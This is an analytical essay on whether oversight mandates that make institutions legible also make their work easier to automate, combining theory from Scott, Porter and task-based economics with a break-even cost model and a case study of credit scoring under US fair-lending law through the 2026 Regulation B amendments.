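# Does making institutions legible for oversight also make them easier to automate?

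## The question and how to test it

Legibility is the degree to which an outsider can see and compare what an institution does, through standard categories, records and rules. A tax office that uses one form for everybody is more legible than a village where the headman remembers who owes what. Governments, courts, insurers and investors press institutions to become more legible because they cannot supervise work they cannot see. They usually do this through an oversight mandate, which is a law, rule or funding condition that requires records, standard categories or checks so that others can supervise the work.

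People who write software to do the same work need much the same material. A programmer needs to know what counts as a case, which facts matter and what follows from them, and a tester needs past decisions to compare with the program's. So a mandate meant to keep officials or professionals honest may also unintentionally make them easier to replace. Automation means having a machine do a task. The machine may advise a person, decide some cases alone, or decide all of them. Substitution is the narrower case in which automation removes a person from a decision instead of helping that person make it.

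The suspicion that legibility for oversight makes institutions easier to automate is hard to confirm, because institutions that keep good records also tend to be large, handle many similar cases and have money for computers. Any of these would favour automation even without oversight. The answer matters to anyone who drafts a transparency rule, because if oversight does hasten automation, some rules that hold people accountable will eventually lead to those people being replaced. If oversight merely tends to come before automation, overseers can ask for better records without that worry.

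### Forests, numbers and audits

James C. Scott, a Yale political scientist and anthropologist, popularized the term "legibility" in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), which opens with the example of forestry in late eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony. Officials there wanted to know how much timber, and so how much revenue, their forests would yield. Old mixed forests were hard to count, and much of what villagers took from them, such as fodder, firewood and game, went unrecorded. Foresters sorted the trees into size classes, worked out the timber in a standard tree of each class, and multiplied by the number of trees in that class. Later they planted new forests to suit these calculations, with trees of one species and one age in straight rows.

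Scott tells the story mainly as a warning, because the tables left out the soil, insects and undergrowth that had kept the old forest healthy, and later plantings did badly. But it also bears directly on automation, because planting the trees in rows reduced the need for skill without introducing any machines. The old forest had required workers who knew it, while a crew with little experience could clear, fell and replant the new one by following a few written rules.

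Farrell and Fourcade (2023) extend Scott's idea to software in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*. They argue that bureaucracies and machine-learning algorithms both sort people and things into categories so that someone can act on them, and that the algorithms partly replace the older paper methods and partly build on them. This similarity makes it plausible that legibility leads to automation, but it doesn't show that this happened in any particular institution.

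Scott's officials wanted to see, while the historian of science Theodore Porter, in *Trust in Numbers* (first published in 1995), asked why the people under inspection so often agree to put their work into figures. His answer was distrust. A close group can rely on private judgement, but a profession or agency that must justify itself to strangers, especially hostile ones, falls back on explicit rules that anyone can check. Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, calls quantification "a technology of distance" and gives two American examples.

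One is accountancy, where leading practitioners argued in the 1920s and 1930s that figures alone often mislead, and that the public would do better to rely on a professional's reading of them. But regulators feared that investors would lose confidence in accounts without uniform categories. The accountants largely lost, and the profession set up its own standards board to keep the Securities and Exchange Commission from dictating all of its rules.

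The other is the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. Friendly congressional committees had long asked few questions about its calculations. A flood control act of 1936 required the Corps to find that benefits exceeded costs before Congress could authorize a flood-control project, but Porter observes that the act changed nothing abruptly. Opponents had more effect. Utilities and railroads sent representatives to hearings, where they made the Corps explain its sampling, traffic forecasts and interest rates. Then the Corps and the rival Bureau of Reclamation fought for more than a decade over a dam on the Kings River in California, using different methods of counting benefits and reaching different answers. That fight led to uniform methods for all the agencies. The date of a statute can therefore be a poor guide to when the work it requires became standard.

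The accountants and engineers gave up some, but not all, of their discretion, meaning the freedom to decide a case on grounds that no rule fixes in advance. Porter adds that accountants still make many quiet judgements behind the appearance of mere computation, and that rules never enforce themselves. A rulebook may therefore not fully describe the work, and a programmer who codes the manual may leave out the judgements that made it usable.

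Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics who popularized the phrase "audit society" in the 1990s, applied the argument to behavior inside organizations. People who expect an auditor arrange their work to leave evidence for the auditor. Power (2021), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, traces this to the audit trail. Staff who produce auditable accounts become disposed to keep producing them, and the practice spreads. Power allows that auditing may still add value to the work it covers.

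*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) describes the process in finer steps, taken from Philip Agre's 1993 account of how firms reorganize work so that computers can track it. Analysts break an activity into basic units and set out rules for combining them, which Agre called a grammar of action. Managers then get people to work that way, equipment records what they do, and the organization stores, audits and analyses the records, often to change the work again. *Accountability Capture* argues that record-keeping for accountability follows the same sequence. The first two steps, breaking work into units and stating how they combine, are also roughly how one specifies a program.

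The evidence is a survey of 100 practitioners about records kept around algorithmic systems. It found widespread record-keeping, friction between internal and external demands, and some resistance from employees. These findings support the claim that record-keeping changes work, but they don't show whether the changed work is then automated.

### Auditable, standardized, or both

Legibility covers two properties, and an institution can have either without the other. Auditability means its records are good enough for someone else to check a decision afterwards. Standardization means different people use the same categories and criteria to decide similar cases.

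One shop owner decides each refund request on a hunch about the customer, then records the item, complaint, decision and reason in a ledger. An accountant could question any entry a year later, even though two customers with the same broken kettle may have been treated differently. Another shop has a sign at the till offering money back within 30 days with a receipt. Every clerk applies the rule the same way, but nobody keeps a record, so no accountant could prove that customers were treated equally.

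Both the sign and the ledger would make refunds easier to automate, but in different ways. A programmer could turn the sign into code in an afternoon without seeing any past refunds. The ledger contains no rule to copy, but after several thousand entries a learning system could find patterns in the owner's hunches, including some the owner would rather not admit to.

Definitions for AI systems also separate auditability from standardization. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines auditability by whether the data, decisions and processes needed for an audit are available, accessible and traceable. It does not require similar cases to get the same result. *When Not to Automate* (2026), a protocol for deciding which tasks a firm should leave to people, requires both properties. Its version for financial services, from the AI lab of the bank Santander, scores each task on fixed inputs from a 40-field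 form. Two evaluators with the same inputs get the same decision (standardization), and a regulator can reconstruct a past decision from the files alone (auditability). The protocol bars language models from the scoring to protect the audit trail. However, ordinary software can compute a fixed formula over set fields, so the decision about which tasks to leave to people could itself be automated.

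### What a mandate leaves behind

An oversight mandate can leave behind three things of use to whoever builds a machine: written rules, labelled past cases, and checks on results.

Written rules state which facts count and what follows from them. Overseers want them so they can tell correct decisions from incorrect ones. A programmer can translate them into a conventional program, line by line if they are precise enough, without any training examples. Rules also settle arguments that would otherwise stall a software project, since someone with authority has already decided what to do when two criteria conflict.

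Labelled past cases are files that pair the facts of a case with either the decision made or the outcome that followed. Overseers want them for sampling and appeals. Developers can use them to train a machine-learning system, which adjusts itself until its outputs match the labels. Which label the mandate preserved matters because a system trained on past decisions will copy the decision-makers' habits, including their mistakes, while one trained on outcomes may do better than they did.

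Checks on results include second readings, sample audits and comparisons with what later turned out to be true. They raise verifiability, meaning how easily and reliably someone can tell whether a result is right. A buyer can use an existing check to compare a machine's work with the staff's before installing it, and to monitor the machine afterwards. Developers can also train AI systems directly on results that a computer can check.

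A single mandate need not produce all three. A law may require reasons for every decision without fixing the criteria, which creates many files but no rules. Developers may also be unable to use the records. Paper files in a locked room, or digital files under a strict privacy law, may fully satisfy an overseer but be useless to a developer. So a mandate alone is weak evidence that oversight made automation easier. The evidence is stronger if we can trace how the rules, files or checks were used to automate the work.

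### Routine tasks and tacit knowledge

The standard economic account of which tasks computers take over comes from Autor, Levy and Murnane in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). They call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Examples include monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line and much of what bookkeepers, cashiers and telephone operators used to do. A task is nonroutine if people do not understand its rules well enough to write them as code.

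Their model puts this into one line:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β, with β between 0 and 1.

Q is output, L_R is routine labour, L_N is nonroutine labour and C is computer capital. The formula adds C to L_R, so a unit of computing can replace exactly one unit of routine labour. It multiplies the sum by nonroutine labour, so more computing makes each nonroutine worker more productive. The price of computing falls over time, which drives all the other changes in the model: firms buy more computers for routine tasks, the wage for those tasks drops, and workers move towards nonroutine tasks.

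To test it, Autor and colleagues matched official American job descriptions to samples of workers from 1960 to 1998. Routine labour fell from the 1970s onward while nonroutine analytic and interactive work grew. The shift was concentrated in industries that computerized rapidly. It was small and statistically insignificant in the 1960s, before most of the investment in computers. They estimate that changes in tasks explain 60 per cent of the relative shift in demand towards college-educated labour between 1970 and 1998.

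Overseers play no role in the 2003 account, which explains automation by whether a task is routine and how cheap computing has become. It is therefore the most serious rival to any claim about legibility, since an office may have automated simply because computers got cheaper, whatever its regulators were asking for. But a footnote in the same paper suggests how oversight could matter. Autor and colleagues cite Herbert Simon, the economist and computer scientist, who remarked that environmental control is a substitute for flexibility: a machine can often do a task that seems to need adaptable eyes and hands if someone first simplifies the surroundings. A mandate may simplify paperwork in the same way. An intake form with fixed boxes makes claims easier for software to process, roughly as a level floor makes a room easier for a wheeled robot to cross. On this reading, overseers can make a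 nonroutine task routine, and falling computing prices then lead offices to automate it.

Routine work can also go unautomated for a long time. Autor and colleagues note that nineteenth-century technologies sharply raised the demand for clerks because they created routine information-processing that only people could do. A mandate may likewise keep demand for record-keepers high for decades.

In 2003, the limit on all this was tacit knowledge, skill that people use but cannot fully state as rules. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and economists now call this Polanyi's paradox. Autor and colleagues gave two examples of tasks beyond explicit programming, driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque. Machines now do both, because engineers built systems that learn from examples instead of extracting the missing rules from drivers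 and bank clerks. Such systems can pick up regularities that nobody has put into words.

This changes which product of a mandate matters most. When automation meant explicit programming, written rules were the valuable part and old files were of little use. With machine learning, the old files can take the place of the rules. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) still counts tacit knowledge among its four factors, but another is the abundance of data, and the two can have opposite effects on the same job's exposure. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) shows that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can study experts' past decisions and put some of the tacit knowledge behind them into plain language. The purpose is to teach novices, so the result doesn't prove that the models can replace experts. It does mean that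 written rules can now be derived from a good archive of decisions. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that tasks, simple or not, become automatable when someone can measure them.

One objection to the whole idea comes from the Belfer Center's *Seeing Like a Data Structure*, which argues that people no longer have to create legibility by hand because AI tools can produce a semblance of it from raw data. If so, the mandate may be unnecessary for automation, since a developer who can feed a system emails, recordings and scanned letters has less need for standard forms. This objection is reasonable and gets stronger each year. It applies least where the developer has to show that the system decides correctly, because raw data seldom includes an agreed answer to compare with.

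A 2026 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute objects that administration is much more than carrying out a fixed programme, because officials constantly weigh goals that share no common measure. The War Production Board, which directed American industry in the Second World War, had to set military needs against civilian ones, and no archive contains the right answer. Such decisions lack the check on results described above, and better records will not supply one. The objection looks strong for setting policy but much weaker for processing claims, scans and applications in bulk, where the goals are usually settled in advance.

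Consultants already advise managers to look for legible work. *The Foundations of Computational Management* (Jadad-Garcia and Jadad, 2024) offers a Task Automation Index that scores a task from 0 to 4 on each of five conditions: standardized input, well-defined rules, repetition, available data, and an output that someone can verify objectively. A task that totals 16 to 20 is rated highly suitable for automation, and one that totals 3 or less is rated unsuitable. For example, handling refunds in a shop where the owner decides by hunch and keeps no ledger might score 1 each for input, rules, data and output, and 3 for repetition. The total of 7 would indicate limited suitability. If head office then required a standard form, written criteria, a ledger and a monthly audit, the scores for input, rules and data might rise to 4 and the score for output to 3. Repetition would stay at 3, for a total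 of 18.

The shop's scores are invented, and the index is advice to managers, not a finding about which tasks firms have automated. Still, an overseer might demand four of the index's five conditions for its own reasons. The exception is repetition, which depends on the number of cases.

### A cost condition

Being able to automate a task does not make it worth doing. A simple condition, meant purely as an illustration, helps to show where a mandate could tip the balance. An institution that cares only about cost will automate when

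N(h − m − v − e) > F.

N is the number of cases the system will handle over its life. The human cost per case is h and the machine cost per case is m. Checking the machine's output costs v per case, and e is the average loss per case from the machine's extra errors. F is the cost of setting up the system, including finding out the rules, gathering data and proving that it works.

Suppose that h is $20, m is $1, v is $2 and e is $4, so each automated case saves $13. If the institution has to discover its own rules and assemble its own data, F might be $10 million, and the system pays for itself after about 769,000 cases. If the institution has already produced the rules and a clean archive to comply with a mandate, F might be only $2 million, and the system pays for itself after about 154,000 cases. With the same machine, a mid-sized agency could then justify a project that it couldn't have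 justified before.

The same mandate may also affect other terms of the condition. Standardization can raise N by pooling cases. Two regional offices with 80,000 cases each and different rules would both fall short of the 154,000 needed to break even, but with common rules they could share one system for 160,000 cases. Record-keeping can raise h, even if the records provide no useful data for automation, because staff who must document every decision take longer over it. If paperwork raises the human cost per case from $20 to $26, the saving grows to $19 and the $10 million system breaks even at about 526,000 cases.

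Mandates can also make automation harder. A regulator may require a licence before a machine does the work, or a validation study showing that it performs safely, and both add to F. It may also require a person to review each output, which adds to v. Liability for mistakes adds to e.

| Illustrative situation | Saving per case | Set-up cost | Break-even number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No usable rules or archive | $13 | $10 million | about 769,000 |
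| Mandate leaves rules and archive | $13 | $2 million | about 154,000 |
| Rules and archive, but $3 million of licensing and validation | $13 | $5 million | about 385,000 |
| Rules and archive, but checking costs $8 a case | $7 | $2 million | about 286,000 |
| Rules and archive, but checking costs $15 a case | $0 | $2 million | none |

The bottom row differs in kind from the others. An extra set-up cost only delays automation, because the savings from enough cases will cover it. But if m, v and e add up to h or more, automation saves nothing on any case, so the institution keeps its people even if the software is free.

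The law already imposes some of these costs. Chappidi and colleagues explain that the European Union's AI Act requires those responsible for high-risk systems to keep records of how they developed the system and what its limits are, document their checks for bias and error, and build in automatic logging. American agencies must compile the information they considered, the alternatives they weighed and their reasons for choosing. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) notes that an AI model's reasons, if it has any, lie in patterns of internal activity that people cannot currently interpret, so an agency that relies on one will need a new kind of record. A duty that an official meets with a two-page memo could be expensive to meet for a machine. On liability, *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) argues that AI systems fail unpredictably in unusual situations and the consequences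 of those failures are lopsided, so managers hold back from handing over high-stakes decisions even where the technology could handle them.

Logging can also make checking easier. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), on the use of AI to do AI research, notes that AI systems leave extensive logs and intermediate outputs, which can make their work easier to audit than the equivalent human work. So a mandate may raise or lower v on net. As a rough guide, duties on human decisions tend to make a later machine cheaper and duties on the machine itself tend to make it more expensive, though one statute may contain both.

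In this condition, e counts only the losses that the institution bears. If a wrong decision costs an applicant $500 and the applicant never complains, the institution's e is close to zero, and a system can meet the condition while doing a great deal of harm. Appeals, fines and lawsuits raise e by shifting part of the loss to the institution. A mandate that produces rules and archives but gives nobody a practical way to contest a decision would lower F without changing e, which is about the most favourable combination for automation that an overseer could arrange.

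### Four questions

Cost conditions can show that oversight might speed up automation, but historical evidence is needed to tell whether it did so in a given place. Four questions help settle this.

1. **Did the mandate come first, and did it serve oversight?** Many firms standardize for their own reasons, such as cheaper training or easier billing, and a regulator may afterwards adopt the categories the industry already used. The order can also run in reverse, since a machine that logs everything makes an office legible after the automation. A statute's date is only a start here, as the slow progress of the Corps of Engineers suggests, and what counts is when the rules, records or checks came into actual use.

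2. **Did the automation use what the mandate left behind?** Good evidence would be software that encodes the mandated criteria, a model trained on the mandated files, or a trial that relied on the mandated check. Sequence alone does not count. If the developers gathered their own data and wrote their own rules, the mandate was at most part of the scenery.

3. **What else could explain the automation?** Cheaper computing is the standing candidate, followed by rising caseloads, labour costs, competition and general advances in AI. The most telling comparison is with similar work that had no such mandate. If it automated just as fast, the mandate probably made little difference. If heavily audited work stayed with people, something in v, e or the law was strong enough to outweigh the cheaper set-up.

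4. **What happened to the human decision?** A machine that advises, one that decides the easy cases and one that decides everything are different outcomes, and only the last two involve substitution. Many institutions keep a human review, a step at which a person must confirm or may change the machine's output. The step may be real or nominal, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when other evidence speaks against it. Meaningful human control is a stiffer standard: the people in charge have the authority, time, information and skill to change the outcome, and sometimes they do change it. An organization chart will not reveal which of these an institution has. The rate at which reviewers overturn the machine, and the minutes they get for each case, are better places to look.

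## Consumer lending: fair-lending law and the credit score

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which forbade American lenders to treat applicants worse because of their sex or marital status, gave credit scoring a much smaller advantage than people often suppose. Credit scoring uses a formula to turn facts about an applicant into a number that predicts repayment. Most of the largest banks, finance companies and card issuers used it by the end of the 1970s, which makes consumer lending look at first like a clear case of oversight leading to automation, but scoring had begun in the late 1950s.

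### How a loan officer decided

In the early 1970s, a loan officer started with a credit report and added whatever else seemed relevant. *Do We Still Need the Equal Credit Opportunity Act?* (Ritter, 2012) lists income, gender, age, personal history, references and "reputation" among the usual additions. Media scholar Josh Lauer explains in Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms* (2022) that credit managers also tried to guess at an applicant's personality and whether the applicant seemed organized, mature and responsible.

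Some lenders already had a "score card", but used it mainly to train inexperienced staff, who put numbers on the same factors to learn the judgments veterans supposedly made without thinking. Such a card recorded what officers believed about borrowers, which could differ a good deal from what borrowers later did.

Lenders often told single, divorced or widowed women to find a male relative to co-sign a mortgage, and many counted a working woman's wages at half their value or less. Black applicants had considerable difficulty getting credit, and elderly people had few options. A national commission heard many accounts from women at public hearings and reported at the end of 1972. It did not recommend a federal law, but its hearings started the debate that led to one.

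The 1974 Act banned discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction, but only on the basis of sex or marital status. The 1976 amendments added race, colour, religion, national origin and age. They also protected people whose income came from public assistance and people who had used their rights under consumer credit law in good faith.

### The advantage that scoring gained

The Federal Reserve Board, the governing body of the US central bank, wrote Regulation B to put the Act into practice. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over most of that job in 2011. Regulation B sorts every way of evaluating an applicant into one of two classes. One is the "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" credit scoring system. Under the definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 202.2 Definitions* (2022), a system belongs to that class only if it meets four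 conditions:

1. Its data come from comparing creditworthy and noncreditworthy people who applied within a reasonable preceding period.
2. Its purpose is to evaluate creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests, such as reducing bad debts and operating expenses.
3. Its developers built and validated it by accepted statistical methods.
4. The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it as necessary to keep it predictive.

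Everything else is a "judgmental" system, including both an officer's hunch and an unvalidated computer formula. A lender may buy a scoring system from someone else, but must check it against its own customers once it has enough of them.

A lender that meets the four conditions may use age as a predictive variable, but applicants aged 62 or over must get at least as many points for age as the most favoured younger group. If the most that any group under 62 gets is 20 points, a 70-year-old must get at least 20. A loan officer using judgement instead of a scorecard may consider age only where it affects another aspect of creditworthiness. In an example from the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, the officer may not refuse a person for being 60, but may ask whether that person's income will last until the loan falls due.

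So the law neither required nor endorsed scoring. Official commentary in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) applies the Act to all methods of evaluation, judgmental or scored. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2* explains that the four conditions determine when a scoring system may use age to predict repayment. Even with that permission, few lenders consider age in their scoring systems, according to congressional testimony by Sandra Braunstein, then head of consumer affairs at the Federal Reserve Board (*Credit scoring*, Braunstein 2010).

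Parts of Regulation B favour individual judgement. A lender that assesses the reliability of alimony, pensions or part-time wages must look at the applicant's actual circumstances instead of group statistics. It may not use aggregate figures on how likely any category of people is to have children. But the lender can avoid assessing income individually by counting all stated income as reliable, which is the easiest rule to program.

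The four conditions also had some influence beyond age. Braunstein testified that examiners and lenders treat them as a useful benchmark for any scoring system. A lender that met them could expect an easier conversation with its examiner, but that is a weaker incentive than a legal requirement.

### A scorecard from application to refusal

The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) describes how developers build a scorecard. They take a sample of past accounts, traditionally with at least 1,500 that went bad, and relate what the lender knew at the start to what happened later. The usual method is logistic regression, which estimates the logarithm of the odds of repayment as a weighted sum:

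log(good ÷ bad) = a + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Each x is a fact about the applicant, each w is its estimated weight, and a is a constant. The developers convert the weights into points, test the result on accounts they held back from the sample, and drop characteristics that don't predict outcomes in those accounts. A typical model keeps eight to fifteen characteristics. The invented card below has five and a cutoff of 140 points.

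| Characteristic | Points available | Applicant's points | Average just above the cutoff | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time at address | under 2 years 10; 2 to 5 years 20; longer 30 | 10 | 22 | 22 |
| Time in job | under 1 year 10; 1 to 5 years 25; longer 40 | 25 | 27 | 28 |
| Payment record | serious arrears 0; no record 25; always on time 60 | 60 | 45 | 48 |
| Share of credit limit in use | above 90% 5; 50 to 90% 20; below 50% 45 | 20 | 30 | 35 |
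| Bank accounts | none 0; one 15; two or more 30 | 15 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | | 130 | 142 | 153 |

The applicant moved 18 months ago, has held the same job for three years, has always paid on time, uses 70 per cent of a credit limit and has one bank account. The applicant's total score is 130, so the lender refuses the application.

Suppose that 140 points correspond to odds of 15 good accounts for each bad one, and that every 20 points double the odds. A lender that earns $100 on a good account and loses $1,500 on a bad one breaks even at 140. At 130 the odds are about 10.6 to 1, and the lender would lose an average of about $38 per account. Refusing an applicant with 130 points therefore makes commercial sense, even though the applicant has a 91 per cent chance of repaying.

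The lender must now give reasons. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* lets it compare the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the cutoff, and report the characteristics on which the applicant fell furthest short. Here those are time at address (12 points short) and share of the credit limit in use (10 short). It can instead compare the applicant with all applicants, which puts credit use first (15 short) and time at address second (12 short). Either way, the notice may list "length of residence" and "proportion of credit limit in use" without explaining why they matter.

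A scorecard also lets strengths make up for weaknesses. If the same person had used less than half of their credit limit, the total would have been 155 and the lender would have approved the loan despite the recent move. The Federal Reserve Board notes that loan officers often worked with hurdles instead, and could reject an application at the first one without looking at the rest. A two-year residence hurdle would have stopped this applicant regardless of how much credit they had used.

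Capon (1978), in *Discrimination in Screening of Credit Applicants*, disputed that this was fairer, arguing that point systems may be objective and still let lenders discriminate arbitrarily against individuals. Our applicant, who has never missed a payment, might agree.

### Why a lender would rather defend a score

Suppose one loan officer refuses a woman and another approves a man with much the same income and debts. Lawyers call this disparate treatment. It need not involve prejudice, because the law treats the difference as intentional if no credible, nondiscriminatory reason accounts for it (Skanderson and Ritter, 2014, *Fair Lending Analysis of Credit Cards*). The two officers may have weighed the facts differently in good faith, but to show this, the lender has to reconstruct their thinking from notes and memory. If the lender used a scorecard for both decisions, it can produce the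 two applications and add up the points again.

Until 2026, Regulation B also allowed claims of disparate impact, in which a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. Skanderson and Ritter describe a three-step test taken from a Supreme Court employment case. The claimant first shows that an identifiable practice has a substantial disparate impact. The lender then offers a legitimate business justification. The claimant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve the business equally well. A lender with a validated score already has evidence for the second step, because validation means showing that the score predicts default. A loan officer's rule of thumb might predict default just as well, but the lender would still have to show that it does.

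Scores carry legal risks too. A harmful formula affects applicants in every branch at once, and a claimant can easily identify the practice. Federal Reserve staff looked for hidden proxies by building a model from more than 300,000 people's credit records, then re-estimating it on samples limited to one group. Braunstein reported that average scores by race, ethnicity and sex hardly changed, but that length of credit history was partly a proxy for age. Average scores still differed between groups, with Black and Hispanic people scoring lower, because their credit records differed.

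The fear of disparate treatment also gives lenders a reason to stop officers from overriding the score. In its comment on scoring systems, the CFPB notes that these systems generally treat applicants objectively, but that unequal treatment could occur where a lender combines them with individual discretion. A cautious compliance department might conclude that it is safest to give officers no discretion. This is the most direct way fair-lending law could lead to substitution in this case.

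It is harder to show that many lenders took it in the 1970s. In *Credit Scoring and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, Hsia (1978) compared scoring favourably with subjective judgement but warned that it raised new and significant legal issues. A lender reading the law journals of the time would therefore have found the legal case for scoring mixed. The praise from Braunstein and from Skanderson and Ritter came more than thirty years later, long after most large lenders had adopted scoring.

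### What else pushed lenders towards scores

In 1956, William Fair and Earl Isaac founded the company now known as FICO, which designed scoring models for individual lenders. The first users were the credit departments of large stores and finance companies. The fair-lending laws of the 1970s came too late to explain why lenders started using scoring, although they might explain part of its later spread.

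The volume of lending explains a lot more. Ritter reports that American consumer credit grew from just under $7 billion in 1945 to over $100 billion in 1967, well before the Act. Credit cards in particular produced huge numbers of small loans, each with a small expected profit, so a lender could not afford to have an officer study every one. A scoring system is expensive to develop, but the Federal Reserve Board notes that it costs little more to run on a few million cases than on a few hundred. In the cost condition, N is large and m is tiny. Lauer gives much the same explanation, that individual vetting took too long.

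Credit records also developed for commercial reasons. Merchants and finance companies set up local credit bureaus from the late nineteenth century to share information about their customers, and reporting to a bureau is still voluntary. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 regulated how bureaus handled the data, but lenders had been collecting it for decades. When the bureaus computerized in the 1960s and 1970s, their machines had little memory, so they kept facts such as the number of credit cards a person held and dropped subjective impressions of character, which fair-lending law also made risky.

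Even so, the early scorecards relied mostly on data about lenders' own customers, because bureau files were limited and expensive. Regulation B requires lenders to keep records of credit applications, and those records may have helped developers somewhat. But refused applications had no repayment history, and lenders kept borrowers' repayment histories regardless of the rule, to collect what they were owed.

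The Act also covered loans that lenders automated at very different times, or not at all. Scoring was standard among the largest card issuers by the end of the 1970s, but it became common in mortgage lending only in the ten years before 2003, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Credit Scoring Overview*, published that year. Regulation B also covers large business loans, yet in 2007 the Federal Reserve Board still considered human judgement the only practical way to assess them, because these multimillion-dollar deals were few and each was different. The number of similar cases and the supply of data fit this pattern much better than the law's coverage does.

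The Act probably made scoring somewhat more attractive to lenders and officers' discretion somewhat less so, but the industry was already moving toward scoring. Card issuers would very likely have automated without the Act. It is harder to guess whether they would have let officers override the score more often.

### Mortgage buyers and the universal score

For the first three decades, each scorecard was specific to one lender. A bank's model did not suit a department store, whose customers were statistically different. Generic scores, which use only credit bureau records, appeared in the late 1980s. A bankruptcy score came out in 1987, and FICO's first universal score, which any lender could buy, followed in 1989, fifteen years after the Act. The Federal Reserve Board attributes the new scores to cheaper computing, consolidation among credit bureaus, and lenders' wish to find new customers.

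Mortgage lenders were reluctant to use credit scores. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy home loans from lenders, gave the decisive push in the mid-1990s by recommending FICO scores and the bankruptcy score for the loans they bought. Marketplace goes further, reporting that every mortgage application needed a FICO score from 1995. In those years, the two companies also gave lenders automated underwriting software, which combined credit history with facts such as income and down payment and recommended whether to accept the loan.

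A company that buys loans from thousands of lenders cannot watch their loan officers work, so it has good reason to want a number that means the same thing everywhere. Its terms of purchase are a funding condition, and they are more likely than the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to have hastened automation in consumer lending. But they worked differently from a mandate that creates records a developer can later use. FICO had already built the score, and the loan buyers spread its use by asking lenders for the computed score itself.

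The Federal Reserve Board concluded that scoring in the 1990s cut the cost of underwriting and funding mortgages and let lenders compete far beyond their branches. By the time of the Board's 2007 report, Fair Isaac estimated that its scores were used in more than 75 per cent of new mortgages. The scores clearly distinguish higher-risk borrowers from lower-risk ones. Across new accounts in general, about 40 per cent of people scoring below 520 later fell at least 90 days behind or had another serious problem, compared with less than 1 per cent of those scoring 760 or more.

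The effect on approvals is less certain. Federal Reserve staff found that estimated denial rates fell as scores rose in every population they studied, and the Board judged from public comments, earlier research and household surveys that scoring had made credit more available. That evidence shows credit expanding as scoring spread, but it does not show how the same mortgage applicants would have fared with a loan officer. Consistent scoring has not produced equal approval rates, either. Applicants of colour still faced more mortgage denials in 2023, regardless of credit score, income and loan size, according to figures from New York's attorney general cited in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from lawyers challenging the government.

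Loan officers kept some of the work. A score is usually one factor among several, and each lender chooses its own cutoffs. Officers routinely used rate sheets that tied interest rates to scores, which reduced part of their pricing to a table lookup. According to the Federal Reserve Board, one advantage of having a person read the file is that they may notice a mistake in the credit report that a formula would process as correct.

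### Reasons for refusal as a limit on models

The duty to explain a refusal has different effects on different automated systems. Regulation B requires lenders to give the specific, principal reasons for a refusal. According to the passage quoted in BankersOnline's *reg b adverse action*, a forum thread for bank staff, lenders cannot just tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. The reasons must be factors the system actually scored, and the lender cannot leave out any principal reason.

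A points card makes it easy for a lender to meet its duty to give reasons for a denial. Each characteristic adds points independently of the others, so the lender can use subtraction to find where the applicant fell furthest short. A loan officer may find this harder. The officer's reasons must relate to factors in the record that the officer actually reviewed, and outsiders cannot easily check which of those factors decided the outcome.

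The decisions of more complex models can't be broken down this neatly. A model might refuse people who moved recently and also use most of their credit, but accept anyone who has done only one of the two. Changing either fact would reverse the refusal, so neither is more the reason than the other. A model with hundreds of inputs may contain many such combinations, and different methods of dividing responsibility among the inputs can give different lists of reasons. The lender has to choose a method, test it and be ready to defend it, which adds to the set-up cost F and perhaps to the checking cost v.

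In 2023 guidance, the CFPB told lenders that the duty to give reasons applies even when a black-box model makes the reasons hard to identify, and that ticking boxes on a sample form is not enough if it misstates the real reasons. Knight (2024) argued that existing law might force lenders to give up such models with little benefit to consumers, and proposed lighter regulation. This seems to concede that the duty constrains which models lenders can use. The claim that consumers gain little from it is more doubtful, since a person who knows the reason can correct an error or pay down a card. The European Court of Justice limits scores differently in its SCHUFA ruling, which treats a score as an automated decision in its own right if lenders draw strongly on it.

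Still, the American duty limits only some kinds of automation, because a lender can comply without a human in the process as long as its model is simple enough to explain.

### The 2026 amendments and lenders' use of AI

In November 2025 the CFPB proposed to remove disparate-impact claims from Regulation B. It received about 64,500 comments and adopted the changes as proposed in April 2026, with effect from July. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) argues that the Act's text never mentions effects, and that the Federal Reserve Board relied on congressional reports from the 1970s to read them into it. The new rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing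 disparate-impact claims.

The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development corporations sued in federal court on 29 October 2026 to stop the changes. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* calls this the second challenge. Mortgage lenders have less to gain from the amendments than card issuers do, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the separate Fair Housing Act.

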